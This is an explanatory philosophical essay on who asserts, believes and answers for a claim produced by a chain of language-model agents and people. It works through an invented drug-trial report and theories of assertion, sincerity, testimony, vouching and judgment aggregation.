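# Sincerity and shared authorship of AI-produced claims: why a claim with several authors is hard to trace

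## What it takes to make a claim and stand behind it

Many written claims now have several authors, some of them language models. One model may find a fact, another may condense it, a person may edit the wording and somebody else may sign the result. Philosophers of language have long asked what a single speaker must do to make a claim sincerely and stand behind it, and sociologists have studied cases in which one person delivers words that another wrote. Their work supplies most of the vocabulary for the newer questions of who has made a claim that people and models produce together, whether anyone believes it, and who must defend it.

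In an invented trial, 8 of 80 adults on a drug relapse within six months, compared with 16 of 80 on placebo. A company then uses a pipeline of agents to prepare a report on the trial. An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and often tools, and can pass its output to other models. In a pipeline, each agent works on the previous agent's output. Two people handle the text after the agents finish.

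| Contributor | What the contributor does | Wording afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | Finds the trial | 8 of 80 adults on the drug relapsed within six months, against 16 of 80 on placebo |
| Summarising agent | Drops "adults" and "within six months" | 8 of 80 on the drug relapsed, against 16 of 80 on placebo |
| Drafting agent | Turns the counts into a sentence | The drug may halve the risk of relapse |
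| Analyst | Edits for style | The drug halves the risk of relapse |
| Department head | Signs the report unread | No change |

The department head is the signatory, the person whose name the report appears under. The claim is co-produced, meaning that at least two contributors, including at least one model, shaped its content.

These small edits change the claim a good deal. Relapse ran at 10% on the drug and 20% on placebo, a ratio of 0.5, so "halve" is a fair description of what happened to these 160 people. With so few relapses, though, chance could account for much of the gap. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/8 − 1/80 + 1/16 − 1/80), or about 0.40, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 0.23 to 1.10. The counts are therefore compatible with a drug that cuts the risk by about three quarters and with one that raises it slightly. Changing "may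 halve" to "halves" removes that uncertainty from the claim. Omitting the six months matters too, since a drug that merely delays relapse could produce the same counts at six months and no difference at two years.

### Assertion

The sentence "The drug halves the risk of relapse" expresses a claim when somebody puts it forward as true, and doing so is an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) defines assertion as a speech act (something one does by speaking) in which a speaker claims that something holds. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), a paper on whether chatbots can assert at all, points out that somebody who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has asserted nothing. Asserting something also opens the speaker to challenge. Listeners expect her to defend the statement, to give her reasons for it, not to contradict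 it a moment later, and to retract it if it turns out to lack support.

John Searle gave the classic analysis in *Speech Acts* (1969). He broke acts such as promising and asserting into conditions that a speaker meets when the act goes as it should. For assertion, a preparatory condition requires the speaker to have evidence for what she says, and the sincerity condition requires her to believe it. Under the essential condition, her utterance counts as an undertaking that things are as she describes them. A speaker who breaks the sincerity condition still makes an assertion, though an insincere one. If asserting something required believing it, nobody could lie by making an assertion.

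Someone who asserts a claim presents it as their belief, even when they are insincere. That is why "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is", an example from the course text *Speech Act*, sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together. *Speech Act* also contrasts asserting that a black hole sits at the centre of the Milky Way with conjecturing that one does. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to the assertion because a person who asserts something purports to know it, while a person who conjectures does not. The drafting agent's "may halve" is close to a conjecture. When the analyst deleted "may", it became fair for a reader to ask the signatory "How do you know?"

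Philosophers still disagree about how closely assertion depends on belief. Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), proposed that a speaker asserts P when she utters a sentence meaning P and either expresses her belief that P or intends her listener to think that she believes it. Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, objects with the example of a student in an oral examination who gives the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, although he finds the lectures unconvincing. The teacher wants to know only whether he followed the course. Moran thinks the student is making assertions, but is neither expressing his own beliefs nor trying to mislead anyone about them.

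One could reply that the student is reciting rather than asserting, but that disagreement is partly about what "asserting" means, and Moran's own proposal holds either way. He describes a narrower act, telling, in which the speaker wants the listener to believe *her*. Somebody who guides a friend through a mathematical proof doesn't need to be believed in this way, because the steps are convincing on their own. The publishers of a medical report do, because their readers don't have access to the patients or the data and must rely on somebody's word.

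### Sincerity, lying and honest error

Sincerity is the match between what a speaker asserts and what she believes. Moran refines this by saying that a sincere speaker says what she *takes herself* to believe, since people can be wrong about their own minds. For example, a man might have a repressed belief that he is a coward but, as far as he can tell, not believe it. If he calls himself a coward for some ulterior reason, he speaks insincerely, even though his words match his actual belief. For claims about relapse rates, this distinction will seldom affect whether a speaker counts as sincere. But it implies that sincerity takes some self-awareness, because a speaker needs a view of what she believes before she can fit her words to it.

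Truth is not part of this definition. Suppose the analyst is convinced that the drug does nothing and writes "halves" to please a client. He is lying, even if a trial of 20,000 people later finds exactly that effect. If he instead thinks "may" is padding and believes that the drug halves the risk, he is sincere, and if the drug turns out not to work, he has made an honest error. If he thinks the effect is unproven and writes "halves" anyway, he is insincere because he asserts more than he believes. Philosophers disagree about whether he is also lying, because some hold that a liar must believe the statement is false, and others that he need only lack the belief that it is true.

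The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that lying is wrong because it damages speech as a source of knowledge about other minds. In her view, we can learn what people think only from their own testimony. As Nicholas Hatzis explains her argument, lies make that testimony less reliable whatever the liar intended and whether or not anyone suffers. An honest error about a drug does no such damage, but it still leaves the reader with a false belief.

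### Taking somebody's word for it

Testimony is assertion that gives a hearer a reason to believe something on the speaker's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the rough formula "T told S that p" and notes that philosophers dispute which cases count as testimony.

Moran thinks a speaker's sincerity matters to a hearer for more than what it reveals about the speaker's beliefs and, through them, the facts. If that were all, a mind-reader would have no use for testimony. He compares telling with apologising. A woman may see from a friend's face that he is sorry, more surely than any words could show it, and still want him to say so. By saying so he owns up to the remorse and addresses it to her. Likewise, someone who merely infers another person's belief has to work out alone what it is worth, whereas someone who hears it from the speaker can go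 back and ask for clarification or grounds, because the speaker took on the burden of providing them. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, also from 2005, Moran describes this as believing the speaker, as distinct from believing the statement.

Benjamin McMyler concluded in 2011 that someone who believes a claim on another person's word may refer challenges to that person. For example, a doctor who repeats the relapse claim to a sceptical colleague can say that it comes from the report and refer the colleague to the department head.

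Critics of Moran's view answer that an assurance is only as reliable as the person who gives it. If a fool takes full responsibility for a false statement, his hearers have someone to blame but understand the facts no better. Moran partly concedes this, allowing that a speaker can take responsibility in a shallow, confused or deluded way. The criticism seems right as far as it goes. When a speaker is ready to answer for a claim, the hearer knows whom to hold responsible, but whether to believe the claim also depends on whether the speaker was in a position to know.

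Bernard Williams named two qualities a hearer needs in a speaker, Sincerity and Accuracy. The New York Review of Books describes Accuracy as the disposition to seek the best evidence one reasonably can and to weigh it impartially. A speaker can have either quality without the other. Levine writes in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* that it does little good to be sincere about childish fantasies, or to struggle towards the truth and then keep it to oneself.

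A small calculation shows why a hearer should judge a speaker's sincerity separately from her competence. Suppose a speaker answers a yes-or-no question by saying what she believes with probability *s* and the opposite otherwise. Her belief is correct with probability *c*, and her honesty on a given occasion is independent of whether her belief is correct. Her answer is then true with probability *sc* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*), where the second term covers lies that happen to be true. An honest speaker who is right six times in ten (*s* = 1, *c* = 0.6) gives a true answer 60% of the time, and so does a perfectly informed speaker who lies four times in ten (*s* = 0.6, *c* = 1). Someone who only counted their correct answers could not tell them apart, even though the first needs better evidence and the second needs a reason to stop lying.

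### Animator, author and principal

All of this assumes that the person who speaks also chose the words and holds the view. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) thought the word "speaker" too crude because it combines these roles, so he separated them. The animator produces the utterance, which in conversation means physically making the sounds. The author chooses the sentiments and the words to express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, whose beliefs they convey, and who is committed to what was said.

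In ordinary talk one person fills all these roles, and Goffman admitted that he still used "speaker" in that sense himself. But he listed many established exceptions. A clerk who reads a deposition aloud animates words that he did not compose and need not believe. An interpreter at a political speech voices the politician's position, in a text that a speechwriter may have drafted. Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, complains that Goffman's broader theory covers a bewildering range of phenomena, but still treats this division of the speaker as its core.

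Goffman's roles fit the relapse report imperfectly. His author chooses both the content and the words, but no single contributor in the pipeline did both. The retrieval agent selected the trial, the summarising agent cut the content down, the drafting agent wrote most of the sentence, and the analyst supplied its verb.

"Principal" is even harder to apply, because Goffman's definition includes both belief and commitment. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) restates the role as the party "socially responsible for what is said", which leaves out belief. The department head is plainly the principal under Goodwin's definition but only partly under Goffman's, because her signature commits her to a claim she has never considered and has no belief about. Readers will probably still assume she believes it. Goffman observed that people usually hear a bare statement as the speaker's present belief, and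 that hedges put some distance between speakers and what they avow. When the analyst cut "may", he removed that distance for the department head, who did not know it had been there.

### Origin, endorsement and answerability

One party can therefore write a claim, another can believe it, and a third can be responsible for it. So "tracing a claim" can mean finding out where it originated, who endorses it or who is answerable for it. The origin of a claim is the chain of sources and contributors that caused it to have the content it has. This chain goes further back than Goffman's author, since it includes the investigators who ran the trial but wrote none of the report. Endorsement is a person's acceptance of a particular claim as their own, after considering it. Answerability is the duty to defend, correct or withdraw a claim if challenged. A claim is fully traceable when an inquirer can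 establish all three.

A lone eyewitness originates a claim, endorses it and answers for it. For example, a nurse tells a colleague that a patient fell beside the window at noon. The claim originates in what she saw. She endorses it, having been there and thought about what to say, and if the patient's family disputes the time, they will raise it with her. If someone asks the colleague "Who told you?", the nurse's name identifies the person in all three roles, which may be part of why people seldom ask about them separately.

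The same question has a much less useful answer for "The drug halves the risk of relapse", because several contributors shaped the claim in turn. The investigators supplied the counts, the summarising agent dropped the age group and the time limit, the drafting agent turned the counts into a general statement about the drug, and the analyst added the certainty. Much of this work was deletion, which nobody can see in the finished sentence.

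There may be no one who endorses the claim. The investigators would presumably accept a narrower one, limited to adults and to six months. The analyst was thinking about style and may never have asked whether the sentence was true. The department head has not read it, so on the standard definitions she is neither sincere, because she has no belief for the words to match, nor lying, because she doesn't think the claim false. Whether an agent can believe or assert anything is a separate dispute, and settling it would not mean that a person had considered and accepted the claim.

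The head seems answerable for the claim because she signed it, and a doubtful reader may reasonably go to her. But unlike the nurse, she cannot explain from her own knowledge why the claim is true. She would first have to trace where it came from, find the trial, notice the missing words and decide whether to defend, correct or withdraw the sentence. A complete log of the pipeline would help her do that, but it would not show whether she believed the claim when she signed. Readers also cannot tell from her signature that the evidence consists of 24 relapses among 160 people.

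## Who is speaking when a model writes the sentence

The drafting agent in the relapse example produced the sentence "The drug may halve the risk of relapse". If a human assistant had typed it, we would readily say she had made a guarded claim. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can make a claim. Some think models can assert things, at least in part. Others think a person or company asserts them through the model, and still others think nobody has made a claim until a person takes responsibility for the model's words.

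The dispute affects whom a doubtful reader should question. If the agent made the claim, it makes sense to ask whether the agent was sincere. If the company made it through the agent, the company's instructions matter more than the agent's inner workings. If nobody made it, the sentence still has an origin, but nobody has vouched for its truth.

### The model speaks

Chatbots behave much like speakers. Williams and Bayne observe that chatbots defend their statements when challenged, give reasons for them and retract them when corrected, imperfectly but far better than a clock or a recorded message could. They also seem to use words for different purposes. People complain that a chatbot has passed off a falsehood as fact if it makes up a court ruling in reply to a legal question, but not if it makes one up for a short story. This complaint only makes sense if some of the chatbot's outputs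 present things as facts and others don't.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity needs more than the right behaviour to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that their job is to be true or informative, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, doesn't meet the first requirement, because the job of its outputs is at most to be probable. For such a model, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could be a perfectly good continuation of a text by somebody who had made that mistake. Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model. If they train it to be correct, or to stick to what its sources support, its outputs may acquire the function of being true.

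Butlin and Viebahn think that even these fine-tuned models fail the requirement about sanction. As Williams and Bayne set out their argument, a speaker is open to sanction only if:

- listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Training on human feedback may make a chatbot sensitive to this, since people's judgments of its answers shape how it answers later. But Butlin and Viebahn see no way that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They suggest that a chatbot would have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, for the loss to be bad for it, and they find little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

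One argument that a speaker must have something to lose uses the example of a thermometer with a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People therefore monitor its accuracy and it responds to their corrections, yet it seems silly to say that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

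The example would be more convincing if the thermometer lacked only interests, but it also can't explain a reading, ask a question or understand the word "temperature". Williams and Bayne think these other deficits account for our reaction, and that we would be less sure if the thermometer had the missing abilities. That seems a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't show that interests are irrelevant. People sanction false claims partly to make speakers more accurate, and retraining can do that for a model. People also think that someone who misleads others should be made somewhat worse off, and retraining can't do that to a system for which nothing is good or bad.

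Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them with a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked what she did today. It is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only half understand the word, have a shaky idea of what her listener knows, and care nothing for her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne think she is on her way to asserting things, much as a child who manages a few unsteady steps is on her way to walking. They think chatbots are also partway there, though with a different mix of abilities, and find it plausible that the toddler is closer to full assertion.

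This lets Williams and Bayne accept much of the case against chatbots without accepting its conclusion. One objection is that a system trained on text cannot understand words like "red". But blind people partly understand "red" through its connections with other concepts, and most leading models now process images and sound as well as text. Another objection is that assertion requires a capacity for belief. Williams and Bayne reply that models may have internal states that resemble beliefs in some ways, although researchers dispute the evidence.

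A harder objection is that models don't understand other minds. On Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker who asserts something intends her listener to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. She therefore needs some grasp of what other people think. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models have no such grasp, because understanding minds requires a causal theory of them and models cannot learn or understand causal relations. Williams and Bayne agree that models' reasoning about minds is brittle. They reply that children under three arguably lack the full ability too, and that adults often rely on much cruder methods in conversation. This reply is enough to defend proto-assertion, but it doesn't show that models are full asserters.

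Two other philosophers, Green and Michel, doubt that speech acts come in degrees at all. They call promising, asserting and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". That seems right about individual acts, since nobody can half place a bet, but wrong about abilities, since a person can be halfway to learning how to bet. This makes proto-assertion hard to use for tracing a claim. A reader misled by the relapse report wants to know who has to correct it, and even if he knows that a proto-asserter wrote the sentence, he can't tell whether anyone does.

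Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, deny that ChatGPT is an author or makes assertions. They base their argument on why people identify authors. Readers turn to an author for explanations, remember how often she has been right, and praise or blame her. Readers also use her position to judge how seriously to take the text, and may demand compensation if it libels them. An author must therefore have the intentions, beliefs and responsibilities that these practices presuppose, and van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that ChatGPT has none of them.

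On William Alston's definition, a speaker asserts that *p* by uttering a sentence if and only if she takes responsibility for *p* and the sentence explicitly presents the proposition that *p*. Taking responsibility means laying oneself open to blame if *p* is false. ChatGPT has more than once produced a sentence naming Rotterdam as the capital of the Netherlands. On Alston's definition, it did not falsely assert this, because it cannot lay itself open to blame.

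Van Woudenberg and colleagues add that assertion requires knowledge, and that ChatGPT is right only by luck because truth is not one of its design principles. This argument is weaker because, as Butlin and Viebahn allow, developers can fine-tune a model for correctness, and when such a model is right, luck isn't the whole explanation. But van Woudenberg and colleagues think that even a model designed for truth couldn't take responsibility for its statements, so their case depends on a norm-based view of assertion rather than on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such normative accounts, which treat norms as essential to the practice, from descriptive ones. Someone with a descriptive account could say that blame is irrelevant, but would still have to show that models do what counts as asserting, such as expressing a belief.

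One could also say that models make quasi-assertions rather than assertions, and that these inform people just as well. For example, passengers learn about a gate change from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that in the standard case people pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener is trying to find out and to act accordingly. If quasi-assertions depend on such respect, models can't make them, and if they don't, they are a fundamentally different way of informing people.

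Almotahari denies that models have this respect on the grounds that we ought to return the respect of anyone who cooperates with us, and we owe models no such thing. If they did have it, we would be taking advantage of them by not reciprocating. Someone who thinks that models do take users' aims into account could use the same premise to conclude that we owe them something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the drafting agent did not produce a meaningful sentence about a drug, let alone assert it.

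### A person speaks through the model

In a proxy assertion, one party, the principal, asserts something through the words of another, the proxy. Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) applied this idea to programs that turn data into prose, such as one that gives doctors a morning update on an infant in intensive care. These programs can compose messages that no human has considered. Nickel's example is Google's driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, which have more than a hundred steps and which no engineer wrote. He therefore credits the program with the content. But he thinks it would be "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for an assertion, so responsibility has to lie with a person or a company, or with nobody.

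He compares such a program to an eight-year-old, Lisa, whose father Bart sends her out for whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa only has to speak well enough to buy the flour. If someone asks why they bought whole wheat, Bart is the one who should answer. A program that speaks for a company likewise needs only enough skill for a narrow job, because the company takes on the responsibility.

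Nickel even allows for insincerity in this arrangement. Suppose a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. He calls the resulting directions insincere because the designers deliberately made the system depart from the norm of stating the fastest route. His account doesn't attribute any beliefs to the system, but it does require a human plan to deceive. The relapse report involved no such plan, since nobody arranged for the six-month limit to disappear.

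The proxy view is most convincing when an organisation has plainly adopted a system's output as its own. Williams and Bayne discuss a case from Green and Michel in which a police department uses an AI system to issue fines for traffic offences. The department is clearly the principal because it implicitly stands behind whatever the system issues, an arrangement Williams and Bayne call "blanket endorsement". It has made itself answerable for the claims in each notice, even though it has not endorsed any of them individually, since no officer may have read the notice.

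Many conversations with chatbots have no such principal. When a student asks a general-purpose chatbot about Kant, the developer has not adopted the answer, and nobody wrote it in advance the way somebody once wrote "Please mind the gap". The developer may still bear some responsibility for the answer, but that doesn't make the developer its speaker. Van Woudenberg and colleagues point out that parents may have to apologise for a small child's offensive remark that they did not make.

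Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* illustrates the problem with an imaginary assistant, Alexa 2.0, which takes about a year to learn its owner's habits and makes mistakes while it learns. If it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks she can't reasonably hold Amazon to that statement. Amazon owes her a product that works as advertised, and this one does. The case depends heavily on the product, though, because Amazon sold the owner a device and warned her that it would make mistakes. A company that publishes a report under its own name has chosen to address its readers, and can't excuse errors by telling them that its pipeline is still learning about them.

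Butlin and Viebahn raise another objection to the proxy view, taken up by Williams and Bayne, that applies even when the principal is obvious. A proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit, and the principal makes the assertion. A proxy who is free to interpret the principal makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and others can sanction her if she gets this wrong. If chatbots are conduits, they are like talking clocks, and the view ignores everything that made them seem like speakers. If they are interpreters, they need the same understanding, beliefs and openness to sanction as any other asserter, which the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

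Cases where one person writes for another suggest that these aren't the only options. A ghostwriter drafts a chapter of a politician's memoirs, including an account of a budget meeting, and the politician reads and approves it. The ghostwriter chose the words and perhaps some of the content, so she was more than a conduit, but the politician is the one telling readers what happened at the meeting. A contributor can therefore shape a claim a good deal without asserting it, provided that somebody else adopts it. Van Woudenberg and colleagues, following the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, describe a similar range in office letters. An executive may dictate every line, or say "Tell them that there is a meeting tomorrow" and leave the wording to a secretary. Van Woudenberg and colleagues count the executive as the author even when the secretary writes without any instruction because she knows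 the executive's mind.

Butlin and Viebahn's objection works better against a chatbot that replaces a press secretary. Suppose a press secretary who hasn't been briefed on a tax tells a reporter that the minister opposes it. The minister had no chance to approve her words, but she has made an assertion about his views, and reporters will trust her less if she is wrong. If a chatbot gives the same answer, the ministry may well be responsible for it, and reporters can still complain to the ministry. But nobody with a reputation to lose has judged what the minister thinks, so reporters no longer have the judgement they used to rely on.

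When a speechwriter drafts a statement for a minister, the minister makes the claim by adopting or releasing the words, whether a person or a model wrote them. If the speechwriter saves the sentence "Crime fell by a tenth last year" in a shared folder that nobody opens, it would be odd to accuse the minister of having claimed this. He does claim it if he reads the draft aloud. Arguably he also claims it if he has told his staff to publish every draft at noon, since he has then agreed in advance to speak through texts he hasn't seen.

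### Nobody speaks until someone vouches

If what matters is releasing or adopting the words, one could say that a model speaks for nobody and that its output is nobody's claim until a person adopts it. Van Woudenberg and colleagues imagine a snail whose trail on the beach happens to read "I love you". The trail declares nobody's love until your partner writes "Really!" beside it and signs her name. A card in a shop that reads "You can do it!" also does little to encourage anyone until a friend signs it. They think ChatGPT's texts can acquire an author in the same way.

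Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, build a theory of testimony on a similar thought. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's premise that to assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and others may ask her to justify what she said. Her commitments extend to what she does. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that he ought to leave, doesn't really mean it. The argument then runs as follows:

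1. Asserting a claim is an act for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert claims, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So either a person vouches for a machine's output or the output is worthless as evidence.

Vouching means taking responsibility for the truth of an output that someone or something else produced. The "testimony gap" is the absence of anyone who has given their word for the output. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this gap because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine long before anybody uses it. In their view, we are trusting those people when we think we are trusting the machine.

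Most of the dispute will be about the second premise. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by arguing that responsibility makes sense only for beings capable of remorse and suffering, and that we couldn't tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this is controversial but say that any other reason for denying that machines are responsible would serve as well. They are right about the logic, but someone who thinks that machines *can* be responsible will reject the argument at this point.

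The fourth step seems too strong. Sparrow and Flenady borrow Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. They accept that one can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as one can from a photocell. But in their view, one can't treat the squawk as a judgement, with everything that a judgement commits a speaker to. A reliable signal is still a reason to believe something, though. If a doctor has checked a model's summaries against 500 trials and found three errors, she has good evidence about the next summary and doesn't need anyone to vouch for it. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she is then responsible for relying on it. That's fair, but the output wasn't worthless to her. It would have been worth little to a reader who knew nothing about the model's record, and most readers of a published report are in that position.

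Vouching for a system is different from vouching for one of its claims. Suppose a pipeline gets 95% of its claims right and its errors are independent of each other. A manager could honestly vouch for it as highly reliable. But a report with 40 claims would contain two false ones on average, and the chance that all 40 are true would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Her assurance gives readers a reason to trust each claim, but she hasn't endorsed any particular one, and she would be unwise to promise that the whole report is correct.

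Sparrow and Flenady worry about the people who vouch for AI outputs. If somebody challenges a voucher and she replies that the claim came from the machine, she has offered an excuse rather than a justification. A justification would give her reasons for thinking the machine reliable, and she may not have any that bear on the disputed claim. Worse, an organisation may hold someone responsible for outputs that she never agreed to vouch for or had no means of checking, which Sparrow and Flenady think can be unjust. For instance, an employer might name a nurse as responsible for an AI system's diagnoses when she has no way to test them.

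Sparrow and Flenady say that whether a person may vouch for a machine's output depends on her qualifications and place in a community, as well as on the technology. She usually needs some way of assessing whether the machine works properly, but she doesn't always need to know how it works inside. A record of observed reliability may be enough if her peers respect her judgement. Sparrow and Flenady compare these standards to judge-made law, in which later judges can overturn earlier rulings. A community may accept somebody's vouching today and decide later that it was irresponsible, so they conclude that people can only cover the gap without closing it.

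Löhr thinks that refusing to treat chatbots as speakers has a drawback. When a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, he is responsible to you in particular for the truth of what he says and for having good reason to say it. Chatbots appear to make such statements all day, yet in many cases no human has any such responsibility to the listener. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap, and he sees a dilemma in how to respond. We could broaden our idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or we could deny that chatbots speak, which he thinks leaves us without words for what they do. He prefers to broaden responsibility.

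The second option seems to have fewer drawbacks than Löhr suggests. Van Woudenberg and colleagues point out that when people say an automatic door "knew" they were there, they mean only that its sensors responded. Similarly, one could say that a chatbot produced a false sentence without accusing it of breaking its word. Broadening responsibility also has drawbacks. A chatbot can print an apology and a corrected sentence, which may be useful. But if a doctor has already prescribed the drug because of the false claim, the chatbot can't compensate the patient or lose its job. A wider concept of responsibility wouldn't change that, and it might give a company an excuse to blame its software.

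In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) reaches a stricter conclusion than Sparrow and Flenady, using more everyday considerations. He wants people who assert something in public to stake some of their reputation on it and be available for follow-up questions. He also wants to be able to trace claims back to whoever first made them. Suppose Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says that she is a cheat, and David decides on this basis that people should shun Alice. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has one source where he thought he had two. Likewise, ten reports that the drug halves relapse might all go back to one trial of 160 people.

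A person who checks a model's text and signs it could meet these demands by staking her reputation, answering questions and citing the trial. But Benson-Tilsen also wants a text to show how its writer thinks, down to the choice of words, and a signature can't add that. He argues that even if models turned out to have minds, a model's text would not be *your* testimony. He concedes that the more you change the text, the less his objection applies. How much the objection matters probably depends on the kind of text. Someone reading an essay on grief may want the writer's own thoughts above all, while someone reading about relapse rates mainly wants correct counts and a person who will answer for them.

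Another way to deal with the gap is to define a new kind of testimony for machines. Freiman (2024) suggests in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that a technology delivers "AI-testimony" when its output has propositional content, when it generates and delivers that output with no other human directly involved, and when people experience the output as similar to a human's. This definition avoids crediting machines with human-like agency, but its second condition excludes any claim that a person helped to shape. If the drafting agent had sent "The drug may halve the risk of relapse" straight to a doctor, the message could have counted as AI-testimony. It no longer could once the analyst had deleted "may" and the department head had signed the report. It isn't straightforward human testimony either, since neither of them looked at the evidence or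 meant to give their word for this particular claim.

### The sentence about relapse

Even if models can make assertions, no model asserted that the drug halves the risk of relapse. The drafting agent wrote "may halve", so at most it asserted or conjectured something weaker. On Williams and Bayne's view, it might be a proto-asserter of that weaker claim, while on Butlin and Viebahn's view, or van Woudenberg and colleagues', it asserted nothing. The stronger claim first appeared when the analyst removed "may" for style.

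On the proxy view, the claim belongs to the company or to the department head who signed for it. The principal is easy to find because the company set up the pipeline and published the result, but it is harder to say what sort of proxies the agents were. Nickel treated the summarising programs of his day as mere media because they picked out sentences from a source and tidied them up. The summarising agent here changed the message by dropping the age group and the time limit. Nickel also holds Bart responsible for the flour "so long as Lisa did her job adequately". Since the pipeline did not do its job adequately, the proxy view needs a further rule, from law or custom, to settle whether the principal must answer for what a bad proxy says.

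On the vouching view, nobody had claimed anything about the drug until the department head signed. Her signature made her answerable for the sentence, but by Sparrow and Flenady's standards she was probably not entitled to vouch for it, because she had not tried to find out whether it was true. Still, it does not seem unjust to hold her responsible for it, since she could have read the report and asked to see the trial. That would be harder to defend if the company had given her 400 such reports to sign that day.

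## Sincerity when a claim has several authors

People who read everything, think hard and write every word themselves can publish a claim that none of them believes. The difficulty therefore doesn't come entirely from the agents or from the department head's carelessness in signing a report she had not read.

### A conclusion that every author rejects

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are writing a report on whether clinics should adopt the relapse drug. They agree that clinics should adopt it if and only if it prevents relapses, its side effects are tolerable and its benefit lasts beyond six months. Each of them thinks a different one of these conditions is not met.

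| | Prevents relapses | Tolerable side effects | Lasting benefit | Clinics should adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three authors vote on the premises and then draw the conclusion that follows, they will recommend a drug that all three think clinics should not adopt. If they also vote on the recommendation, they will accept all three premises in their report but reject the conclusion that follows from them.

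List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a case with the same pattern, in which three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They credit legal scholars, among them Kornhauser and Sager, with finding the problem in courts. For example, two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant's behaviour would breach such a contract, while only one judge finds both and would hold the defendant liable.

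One might hope for a better voting rule, but List and Pettit prove that no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of individual views, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them;
- give every member equal weight;
- treat propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same votes get the same verdict;
- always produce group views that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

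In practice, groups give up one of these. They can let a lead author decide, but then the report contains her views, and readers learn little from the other names about who believes it. They can give priority to the premises, which at least lets them offer reasons for the conclusion. Or they can stay silent on some questions. A rule that requires more than three quarters of the votes will never produce a contradiction when there are four propositions to decide. In a group of three that means unanimity, so Ana, Ben and Chloe could publish only that clinics should not adopt the drug. All three would believe this, but they couldn't agree on a reason to give.

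If they vote on the premises instead, they end up with a recommendation that none of the three believes, even though nobody has to be dishonest. They could give a reader a good explanation of how they reached it.

### A conclusion that nobody can check

Authors who agree with each other have a different problem when they divide the work. Suppose the conclusion of a larger report is right if and only if ten parts of the work are right, and a different person does each part. Each person is 95% confident in her own part, and errors in one part are independent of errors in the others. Each can then sincerely say "My part is right", but should be only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) confident in the conclusion.

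To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would need to be about 99.5% confident in each part. With fourteen parts at 95%, their confidence in the conclusion falls to 49%, so they ought to think it slightly more likely to be wrong than right. These figures are correct only if the errors are independent. If errors in the ten parts always occurred together, perhaps because everyone used the same faulty data, confidence in the conclusion could be as high as 95%. If no two could occur together, it would be 50%.

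The ten people often can't fix this by checking each other's work, because they divided it according to their skills. In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig described this as epistemic dependence, where a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think somebody else has the evidence. Bird and Hills (2024) argue in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* that the division of labour in science makes it inevitable, and common, for experts to assert things they know only second-hand. They are replying to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who thinks experts should not do this.

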